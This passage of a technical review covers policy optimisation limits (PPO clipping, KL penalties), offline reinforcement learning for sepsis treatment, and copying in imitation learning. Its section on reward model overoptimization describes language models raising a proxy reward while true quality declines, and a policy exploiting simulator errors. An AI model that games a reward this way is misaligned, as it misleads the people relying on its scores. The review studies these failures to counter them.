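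In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) show that clipping isn't a trust region, though it is often described as one, partly because it doesn't keep the ratios in range. Once a ratio leaves the range, that action stops contributing to the update, but other actions still contribute. Because all the actions share the network's parameters, these updates can push the ratio further out. On almost all the tasks, Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4, although the upper limit was 1.2.

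Second, PPO checks only the actions that appear in the data. Suppose the old policy chose among three doses with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the data contain only the first dose. If the new policy's probabilities are 50, 50 and 0 per cent, the ratio of new to old probability for the first dose is still 1. But the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one is infinite, because the new policy never chooses the third dose.

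The infinite KL divergence here is less serious than it sounds, because the improvement guarantee rests on *total variation*. This is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and it equals 0.2 in this example. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) argues that PPO would enforce a trust region of this kind if the ratios stayed between 0.5 and 2, but the ratios that Wang and colleagues measured did not stay in that range.

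Part of the stability that people credit to clipping comes from small training steps. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that PPO without clipping, at a well-chosen small learning rate, kept the average KL divergence between successive policies low on all eight simulated robot tasks. This is compatible with the score of −0.39, because that comparison held the learning rate fixed. But a developer can't use the clipping range alone to infer how far a policy has moved.

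### Explicit limits for language models

PPO and its variants became the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. A model chooses each word or word fragment (a *token*) from a very large vocabulary, so most tokens have tiny probabilities. A limit on the ratio of new to old probability allows much smaller absolute changes for these rare tokens than for common ones. For example, a token that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent has a ratio of 2, far outside the usual range, even though its probability has changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The range does permit a fall from 90 to 72 per cent, a change of 18 points, because the ratio is 0.8.

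Several papers in 2026 therefore replaced the ratio with a measure of divergence. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes blocking an update when the divergence between the old and new distributions exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further. The full divergence over the vocabulary is hard to compute, so this method and the one in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) use approximations that are easier to compute.

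Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, explain that clipping is weak because the distance of ρ from 1 for a single token is a noisy estimate of the total variation over all tokens. They weight each token's contribution by its probability under the old policy, which gives rare tokens more room. Combined with a KL-based limit, this raised average scores across eight benchmarks by 50 per cent in mathematics and 14 per cent in coding over the ordinary clipping rule. Part of the gain thus came from letting the policy move further where the old limit had been needlessly tight.

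Clipping also doesn't bring back a policy that has already moved too far, because the incentive outside the range is zero. In 2019, Wang and colleagues added a "rollback" term that pushes such a policy back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) does the same for language models with a smooth penalty on the change in a token's probability.

The right limit may also depend on how much there is to gain. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write eight answers to each problem. If only one is correct, it has a large advantage over the group average, and its probability rises quickly until it reaches the limit. If seven are correct, each provides little new information, but a fixed limit lets its probability rise just as far. Jia, Wang and colleagues widen the limit for rare correct answers. With this change, a small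 model solved 44.0 per cent of a set of competition problems at the first attempt, compared with 41.3 per cent under a fixed limit.

The largest estimated advantages are also the most likely to be too high, a problem called the optimizer's curse. It is less of a concern here because a program checks each answer, so there is little doubt that the rare answer is correct. A sepsis model has no such check, so a wider limit for its most promising doses would favour those whose recorded results owed the most to luck.

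### The last policy or a fixed reference

A trust region moves along with the policy, because each update measures its distance from the one before. Developers of language models often add a second limit that stays put. They choose the policy π to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the *reference model*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the optimisation is exact, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(reward/β). The same formula holds for a single penalised update from the last policy, with that policy in place of π_ref.

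A fixed anchor limits how far the policy can move in total, while an anchor that moves to the latest policy after each update limits only how fast it changes. Suppose an answer has a reward of 1 and an initial probability of 10 per cent, all other answers have a reward of 0, and β = 1. With the fixed anchor, the probability rises to 23 per cent and stays there however long training lasts. With the moving anchor, each update multiplies the odds by 2.72, so the probability rises to 23, 45, 69, 86 and then 94 per cent over five updates.

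Which is better depends on how good the starting point is and how much the reward can be trusted. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the reference penalty when training a model to reason at length, because they expected a good policy to end up far from the initial one. Their rewards came from checking the final answers to mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues kept both anchors because they trained on fixed records with no such check.

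### Distance and forgetting

Staying near the original model can preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught models new tasks using either reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, or supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate answers from elsewhere. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability.

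The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and for language models it explained 71 per cent. For the small experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also constructed training answers that solved the new task with the least possible divergence. Supervised training on those answers led to even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the size of the divergence mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

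Reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model than imitation did, even without a KL penalty. A model that learns from its own attempts can only reinforce answers it already gives sometimes, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to reach one near its starting point. Imitation can train it to give answers it would almost never have given before.

This reason for continuity does not depend on the estimates being noisy. The new policy may be as good as promised on the task developers measured and still be worse elsewhere. The evidence for language models is mainly a correlation, found in models of a few billion parameters, and divergence on the new task left more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

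### When the measured reward and the true reward part ways

A fixed anchor matters most when the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can move before such a reward becomes a poor guide. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models to predict its preferences, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked the language model's scores under both the proxy and the gold model.

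As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold score, measured as a gain over the initial model, followed one of two formulas:

- For best-of-n sampling: D(a − bD)
- For reinforcement learning: D(a − b ln D)

Gao and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each method and each proxy size. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which is the selection step that produces the optimizer's curse. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.26 for n = 25.

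The first formula has the same shape as the toy calculation with a squared allowance for error, where the net gain was 6d − 6d². The gold score peaks at D = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, it peaks at D = 2, where the KL divergence is 4, and returns to zero at D = 4, where the divergence is 16. The second formula peaks where ln D = a/b − 1 and falls more slowly afterwards. In both cases, the gold score peaks well before the proxy score stops rising, so the proxy score alone can't show when to stop.

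Proxies that were larger or had more training data allowed more progress before the decline. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning limited how far the model moved, but it did not raise the gold score that the model reached at a given distance. Its effect was much like stopping the training early.

Later work has tried to improve the direction as well. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several proxies and used the lowest of their scores, or lowered the average score where the proxies disagreed. This nearly eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Disagreement among proxies identifies answers with doubtful scores more precisely than distance from the initial model does.

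Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. This sometimes happened within the first pass through the data.

A small KL divergence doesn't always keep the error small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no divergence and be no more useful than the initial model. Suppose one answer in a billion has a proxy score of 100,000 by mistake. Raising its probability to one in a thousand produces a KL divergence of only about 0.013 and adds 100 to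 the average score. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not appear to have such errors, so the result is more a warning about what a KL limit can guarantee than a description of current systems.

### Many small updates, and small updates with large effects

A limit on each update does not limit the total change over many updates. Suppose a policy draws a norepinephrine dose from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 micrograms and a standard deviation of 0.05. A KL limit of 0.01 lets the mean rise by about 0.007 in one update. After 50 such updates in the same direction, the mean is 0.45. The KL divergence from the original policy is then 25, or 2,500 times the limit, because it grows with the square of the distance. If new data are collected after every update, they can reveal along the way that the higher doses do harm, but a model trained on fixed records has no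 new data to reveal this.

Limiting changes to a network's parameters does not necessarily limit changes in its behaviour. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 20 per cent of the channels from one type of layer in a trained language-model agent. Similar cuts do little harm on single questions, but the agent's success rate at a simulated online shopping task almost collapsed. In a long task, one wrong action early on can derail everything after it.

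Even a tight limit on how far the policy's probabilities move allows an abrupt change in what the user sees, because many systems show only the most probable action. If a policy gives the lowest dose a probability of 51 per cent and the highest 49, an update that swaps these figures has a KL divergence of 0.0008, less than a tenth of TRPO's limit, but the recommendation jumps from the lowest dose to the highest. Such flips are common in training and are known as policy churn. A system could avoid this by choosing its recommendation at random according to these probabilities, since the update would then barely change how often it recommends each dose. But the same patient could then get the lowest dose at one decision and the highest at the next, even without an update.

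## Learning from past records: staying near what has been tried

A model trained on fixed records can't learn what would have happened after a treatment that nobody gave. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes sepsis policies that tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. Hardly any had gone untreated, so the records contained nothing to lower the estimated value of withholding treatment, and the policies made a dangerous extrapolation error.

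The *support* for an action in a given state is the number of recorded cases with a similar state and action. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only actions with enough cases to evaluate. But what counts as a similar case depends on how the researcher groups patients. The team sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with a different random start for the sorting algorithm. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent. Both the recommended treatment and its apparent support can therefore depend on arbitrary choices in how patients are grouped.

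### Copying the baseline where cases are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a simple rule, known as SPIBB. The *baseline* is the policy already in use, which also produced the records. The developer sets a minimum number of cases, N₀. For every action with fewer cases than that in a given state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability:

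π_new(a|s) = π_baseline(a|s) if N(s, a) < N₀

All the remaining probability goes to whichever well-supported action has the highest estimated value.

Suppose 200 patients in the same state each received one of five vasopressor doses, and N₀ is 20. This invented example has only one decision, so the value of a dose is the share of patients given it who survived.

| Dose | Cases | Survived | Doctors' policy | Highest estimate | SPIBB | Looser variant |
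|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 65 (72%) | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low | 70 | 53 (76%) | 35% | 0% | 95% | 99% |
| Medium | 30 | 22 (73%) | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High | 8 | 5 (63%) | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Very high | 2 | 2 (100%) | 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

A policy that follows the highest estimate gives everyone the very high dose because two patients survived it. SPIBB gives the two rare doses as often as the doctors did and switches the other 95 per cent of decisions to the low dose. Its estimated survival rate is 75.4 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent for the doctors. SPIBB's looser variant can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, so it stops giving the high dose, which had poor results.

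The threshold N₀ determines how far the policy can move from the doctors' policy. If N₀ is 2 or less, the very high dose counts as well supported and the policy gives it to everyone. If N₀ is above 70, the result is exactly the doctors' policy.

Copying probabilities has a drawback in medicine. A doctor who gives a very high dose to one patient in a hundred probably has a reason, but the recorded state may not include it. SPIBB would give that dose to one patient in a hundred at random. The rule also doesn't account for the patient's current dose, so someone on the high dose would usually drop straight to a much lower one.

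Laroche and colleagues prove that SPIBB is unlikely to do much worse than the baseline if the threshold is high enough. In theory, that threshold is enormous. They start from an earlier result, which guarantees that the best policy in the estimated model loses at most ζ, with probability 1 − δ, if every state-action pair has at least this many cases:

8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ)

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V is the largest possible return. The AI Clinician has 750 states, 25 actions and returns between −100 and 100. With γ = 0.99, a permitted loss of 10 points and 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires more than four billion cases of each action in each state. SPIBB does not need every state-action pair to reach the threshold, but its guarantee depends on the threshold in a similar way. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 10 and 20,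 so the support for those values comes from experiments.

One experiment by Laroche and colleagues used a five-by-five grid in which an agent had to reach the opposite corner. They generated 100,000 datasets and examined the average of the worst 1 per cent of results. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often learned catastrophic policies, even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large dataset contained only one or two examples, and a lucky result made those actions look good. The looser SPIBB variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst runs, and the stricter one came close. The looser variant was usually safer, although it has no proof of safety.

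Caution can also go too far. A competing method chose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, given the uncertainty about each action. That policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest, and did not head for the goal.

How much SPIBB helps depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods kept their losses small in the worst 1 per cent of runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was safe and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets.

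*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) softens the original method's all-or-nothing threshold by allowing some change even for uncertain actions. It reports better safety and better average performance than the original. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026) applies the idea to intensive care for children treated with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

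### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Counting cases is difficult when states are continuous, because no two patients have exactly the same measurements. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed how a model learns its values instead. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the usual training error:

α · [average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions]

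Minimising this penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of actions that appear in the records. If the values are in a table and there is no approximation error, each one falls by

α · [π(a|s) / π_behaviour(a|s) − 1]

In the dosing example, a policy that always gives the very high dose chooses it 100 times as often as the doctors did, so the reduction is 99α. For a policy that always gives the low dose, the reduction is 1.86α. With α = 0.5 percentage points, the estimates become 50.5 per cent for the very high dose and 74.8 per cent for the low one. If α is below about 0.25, the very high dose still has the higher estimate.

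The reduction depends on the proportion of cases in which doctors chose an action, not the number. A dose that 2 of 200 patients received gets the same penalty as one that 2,000 of 200,000 received, although the second estimate is far more precise. The developer can compensate by choosing a smaller α for a larger dataset, as *A Maintenance Planning Framework using Online and Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, but the same α still applies to states with many records and states with few.

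Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, including that the policy changes slowly during training, the method's estimate of a policy's value is no higher than the true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's own actions, not to each action separately, because the formula raises the estimate for any action the policy uses less often than the doctors did.

Like SPIBB, the method works less well when the records are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed an expert's records with those of a random controller in simulated walking and running tasks, and conservative Q-learning performed worse as the random share grew. The penalty draws a policy towards the recorded mixture, however bad it is. In medicine, the penalty can also preserve harmful habits. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning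 for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that standard measures of imitation can't detect whether a policy follows clinical principles.

### Testing a policy before its release

A developer can also let the algorithm propose any policy, then test it cautiously before adopting it. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced this approach in 2015 as *high-confidence policy improvement*. It uses importance sampling, which weights past records, to calculate a lower confidence limit on the new policy's value. The new policy replaces the old one only if this limit is higher than the old policy's value.

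Suppose the current survival rate is 73.5 per cent and the estimate for a new policy is 80 per cent. If n patients effectively contribute to the estimate, the lower 95 per cent limit, in percentage points, is roughly

80 − 1.645 · 40/√n

The limit is 66.8 per cent with 25 patients, so the developer keeps the old policy, and 74.9 per cent with 167 patients, so the new policy passes. The new policy would need at least 103 patients to pass. These patients' records must not have been used to choose the new policy, or the optimizer's curse will inflate the estimate.

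Laroche and colleagues included this method in their grid experiment. It was nearly safe, but its policies remained much worse than the best possible one. Its advantage is that it needs no model of how one state leads to another. Its main weakness is that the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of decisions in each record.

### Why estimates weaken as a policy departs from practice

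The samples of 25 and 167 patients in that calculation are real. Gottesman and colleagues learned a sepsis policy from the records of 19,275 patients, using the same number of states and actions as the AI Clinician. Three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote the paper, but the policy was different. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, only 25 on average had received the recommended treatment at every step and so counted towards the estimate.

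Those 25 patients also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Short records are the most likely to match a policy at every step, so the weighting favours patients who leave intensive care quickly or die early. Gottesman and colleagues then tried the fixed policy closest to doctors' actual practice, which always gives the treatment that doctors chose most often in each state. Even this policy matched only 167 patients, whose records averaged six steps.

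The resulting estimates can rank policies absurdly. Gottesman and colleagues compared the learned policy with the doctors' policy, random treatment and no treatment. One weighted estimator ranked no treatment best. That estimate counted only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with.

Estimates from a model of the patients were more stable but too optimistic. On the study's scale, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived would have been worth about 50 if stays kept their usual length. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors' policy when estimators combined such a model with weights, but not when they used weights alone.

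Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several treatments some probability, because more patients then have a weight above zero. Such a policy could also show a doctor several options, with the model's confidence in each, and let the doctor choose.

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) reported more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The measured performance of algorithms varied significantly with the evaluation method and the way researchers set up the problem, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compared plain imitation of doctors with conservative Q-learning and a method that restricts a policy to familiar actions. The confidence intervals for their estimated values overlapped, so the study could not establish that either of the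 other two methods improved on imitation.

### The plot of agreement and mortality

Researchers have often supported a policy with simpler evidence, a plot of mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The plot is usually U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses match, which seems to suggest that patients do best when doctors follow the policy. Komorowski and colleagues reported this pattern for the AI Clinician.

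Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their learned policy and found the U shape. They found it again when they plotted random treatment and no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

A hypothetical example explains the result for no treatment. Suppose mortality is 10 per cent among patients who receive no vasopressor, 20 per cent among those on 0.1 micrograms and 45 per cent among those on 0.5. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so mortality rises with the dose even if the drug helps. If a policy always recommends zero, the gap between the doctor's dose and the recommended dose is just the doctor's dose. Mortality is therefore lowest among patients whose doctors agreed with the policy, although withholding the drug from everyone could kill many patients.

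Random treatment produces a similar curve because of how researchers group doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so when researchers divide them into quartiles, the typical doses in the lower quartiles are close to zero on the scale of the plot. A policy's plot therefore looks much like the plot for no treatment unless the policy recommends the highest quartile.

Some researchers still report agreement with doctors as a measure in its own right. Wanjari interprets a low probability for the doctor's action as a sign that the action was poor according to the policy. But disagreement alone doesn't show whether the doctor or the policy was wrong. The doctor may have known something the records omit, and *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) calls this the core problem of learning from intensive care data.

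### Familiar treatments that lead to unfamiliar states

Even if a policy always chooses a treatment that was common in the records for patients in the same state, a long series of such choices can lead to a condition that hardly any recorded patient was in. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that conservative Q-learning doesn't prevent this, because it penalises unfamiliar actions but not unfamiliar states.

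The OGSRL method adds a "guardian", a classifier that estimates how densely the records cover each combination of state and action and flags those below a set density. Training then maximises the reward while limiting how often the policy is expected to reach flagged combinations. Two medical constraints also discourage low blood oxygen and low urine output.

Yan and colleagues trained the method on 18,923 intensive care stays and compared versions with and without the guardian. The reward was the inverse of the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, so it was higher when organs worked better.

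| Method | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| The same, with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Model-based method with medical constraints | 0.004% | not available |
| The same, with guardian (OGSRL) | 54.9% | 1.38% |
| Doctors' own treatment | – | 6.32% |

Without the guardian, the model-based method almost never agreed with the doctors. Its vasopressor doses also changed far more over time than theirs, scoring 50.5 on a measure of dose changes. With the guardian, the score was 4.34, the same as the doctors'. Keeping the policy near recorded states and actions removed abrupt changes as a side effect. For conservative Q-learning, the guardian increased agreement with the doctors, but estimated mortality rose slightly.

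The fall in mortality from 6.32 to 1.38 per cent is weak evidence that the policy would benefit patients. Yan and colleagues trained and evaluated it in simulators that predict a patient's next state from similar cases in the records. If a simulator overestimates a treatment's benefit, the policy can learn to use that treatment and then score well for using it. The 6.32 per cent is also much lower than the 21 per cent mortality in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis cohort from the same database, although the two figures may measure different things. The comparison with and without the guardian is more convincing evidence about how to keep a policy near the data.

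### Ranges instead of single scores

Any simulator built from records has to assume something about treatments that doctors rarely gave. Choudhary and colleagues built a simulated ward that treats each rare treatment as an average of the common ones. They estimated a treatment's effects in a given patient state only if the records contained more than 20 cases, and only about one in eight combinations of state and treatment had that many.

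Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, recalculated the scores assuming the opposite, that every rare treatment kills the patient. The survival rate under random treatment fell from 0.78 to 0.01. Under the doctors' policy, it fell from 0.78 to 0.42, because nearly half of the simulated patients received at least one rare treatment.

Alif and colleagues recommend reporting both figures as a range. The lower figure is a safe minimum because nothing can be worse than certain death. The higher figure is a maximum only if rare treatments are no better than the common treatments substituted for them. One policy definitely beats another if its minimum is above the other's maximum.

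When at least one of the two policies used rare treatments, this test settled 46.3 per cent of comparisons, but only 6.6 per cent without the assumption that rare treatments have no hidden benefit. A policy that never uses rare treatments has a single score, and the best such policy scored 0.875. It may still not beat the doctors, who could score as high as 0.892 if the rare treatments they gave were unusually good.

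These ranges assume that the estimates for common treatments are correct. Alif and colleagues also used a different sepsis simulator, in which they knew the true effects of every treatment. None of the 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong when they used the true effects of the common treatments, but 10.6 per cent were wrong when they estimated those effects from simulated records. In a further test, they hid from the model whether patients had diabetes, and 43.7 per cent were wrong. Even a treatment that appears often in the records can therefore have a misleading estimate if the records omit important information.

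### A learned rule that departs from usual care

Staying within the records still leaves room for large changes in practice. In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) examined when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They used the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn a rule that recommends each hour whether to start vasopressin or wait. They then applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

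| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule would nearly triple the use of vasopressin, but doctors had already treated some patients the way it recommends treating most. In a quarter of the cases where doctors started the drug, the norepinephrine dose was 0.17 micrograms per kilogram per minute or less.

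Weighted importance sampling gave the rule a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. In a separate analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours when doctors acted as the rule recommended with hours when they did not. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when the doctors' actions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This analysis is a more careful version of the agreement plot because it adjusts for recorded differences between patients, such as severity of illness.

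The researchers also tested three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when blood lactate exceeds 4 millimoles per litre. Agreement with these rules was associated with higher mortality, so agreement with just any rule does not look beneficial in this analysis. This check is limited because all three rules start the drug at signs of severe illness, so any severity that the adjustment missed would make them look worse.

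The main result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. When they added information about hospitals and intensive care units, the odds ratio in one group of hospitals was 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.01.

Unrecorded differences between patients could also explain the link between agreement and mortality. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both by a ratio of 1.46 to account for the whole effect. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would bring the confidence interval up to 1. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly matter that much.

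Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, raised a different objection in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*. She thinks the study supports starting vasopressin earlier and at lower norepinephrine doses, which guidelines already favour, but does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Doctors may start late because of local habits, or because their hospital first requires a catheter in a large vein. If so, the rule may do better than average practice but no better than a doctor who follows the guidelines.

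Even the narrower conclusion that starting vasopressin earlier saves lives needs stronger evidence than these records can provide. No randomised trial has established when to start it, and Kalimouttou and colleagues call for such trials before doctors use the rule to treat patients.

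## Models that copy the previous action

A model that learns from records can also stay on the current course for no good reason. In most records of ongoing treatment or control, each action is nearly the same as the one before. A model that learns by imitation can therefore predict the next action well by repeating the last one, without learning why the expert chose it.

Suppose a hospital's records contain 1,000 dosing decisions, and doctors kept the previous dose in 950 of them. A model that always repeats the last dose is right 95 per cent of the time but misses all 50 changes. A second model, which responds to the patient's condition, gets 40 of the 50 changes right but changes the dose needlessly in 60 of the other 950 decisions. It is right only 93 per cent of the time, so a developer who compares accuracy would choose the model that never changes the dose.

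The comparison also doesn't show what happens when the copying model sets the doses. In the records, the previous dose is always the doctor's. If the doctor raises the dose at noon, the model is wrong at noon but right again at four o'clock, because it copies the new dose. In use, the model copies its own last dose, so it never makes the change.

### Causal confusion, inertia and copycats

Copying is one form of *causal confusion*, in which an imitator treats something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings the light predicts braking very well, so a model that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, while a model that can't see it has to learn from what is on the road. When the first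 model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of models that imitated experts at simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the model with the extra input predicted unseen expert play more accurately but played worse. They also cite results by Dequan Wang and others from a driving simulator based on a video game. A model that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that did not, but drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

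*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an *inertia problem* in simulated city driving. In the training recordings, a car stopped at a red light is almost always still stopped a moment later, so the model learned to link low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again. More training data increased the share of test drives that failed because the car stayed still. Codevilla and colleagues explain that additional recordings can add ordinary driving faster than they add variety.

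Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, expect a model to copy the previous action when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can work out the last action from its inputs. To measure copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For a simulated hopping robot, the network's squared error was one-eighth as large on the imitator's actions as on the expert's. The imitator was more predictable than the expert in all six simulated tasks, and the more predictable imitators tended to earn lower rewards. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

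Leaving the last action out of a model's inputs may not stop the model from copying it. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that imitation models often infer past actions from successive observations. For example, two camera frames show how fast a car is moving. A sepsis model might similarly infer a recent vasopressor dose from a sudden rise in blood pressure.

### Ways to discourage copying

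Withholding all history from a model also removes useful information. In five of the six tasks Wen and colleagues tried, imitators given two successive observations did better than those given only one, despite the copying.

To find out which inputs matter, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and favour those that earn the most reward. This took tens of trial runs on two simple control tasks. They also asked an expert what to do in the situations where the choice of subset changes the action most, which helped on the same two tasks but not in the video games. Trial runs on patients would be unethical, but doctors could answer such questions about patients in existing records.

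Wen and colleagues train a second network to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and train the imitator to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the training does not penalize the imitator for keeping information about the previous action that helps predict the next one. For the hopping robot, this method raised the imitation error about tenfold but more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. A developer who chose models by imitation error would have rejected the one that earned more reward. The method did not yet significantly improve performance when the inputs were images.

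*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* gives more weight in training to moments when the expert's action changes. In the hospital example, counting each change 19 times would give the 50 changes the same total weight as the 950 repeats. The copying model would then score 50 per cent and the responsive model 87 per cent. But with this weighting, one missed change counts as much as 19 needless ones, which may be wrong when each change carries a risk.

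Codevilla and colleagues trained their driving network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image, so that it would learn visual cues such as free space and traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town without traffic, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent. Some cars still got stuck, and the researchers say the method is not a final solution.

### Results since 2025

Some newer imitators have the opposite fault and make too little use of the past. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied *diffusion policies*, which produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random values. They predicted each action from earlier ones, then divided the error for the expert by the error for the imitator. A ratio above 1 is a sign of copying, because it means the imitator's actions are more predictable than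 the expert's. Older imitators scored above 1, but diffusion policies scored far below it. Training these policies to reproduce past actions as well as predict future ones brought the ratio close to 1 and raised success rates.

This remedy did not work on every task when *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later tested it on real robots. The four tasks required memory, such as searching drawers without opening the same one twice. Policies trained to reproduce past actions succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at swapping mugs but never completed the drawer search. Policies that saw the full history without this training sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

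Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to demonstrations covering only a few of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with length. In their method, a separate vision-language model picks out a few key past events, such as a drawer being open, and the policy receives these along with the current view. Its average success rate was 53.6 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent for policies given the full history and 14.4 per cent for policies given none. On the mug task, the full-history policy caught up when it had enough demonstrations.

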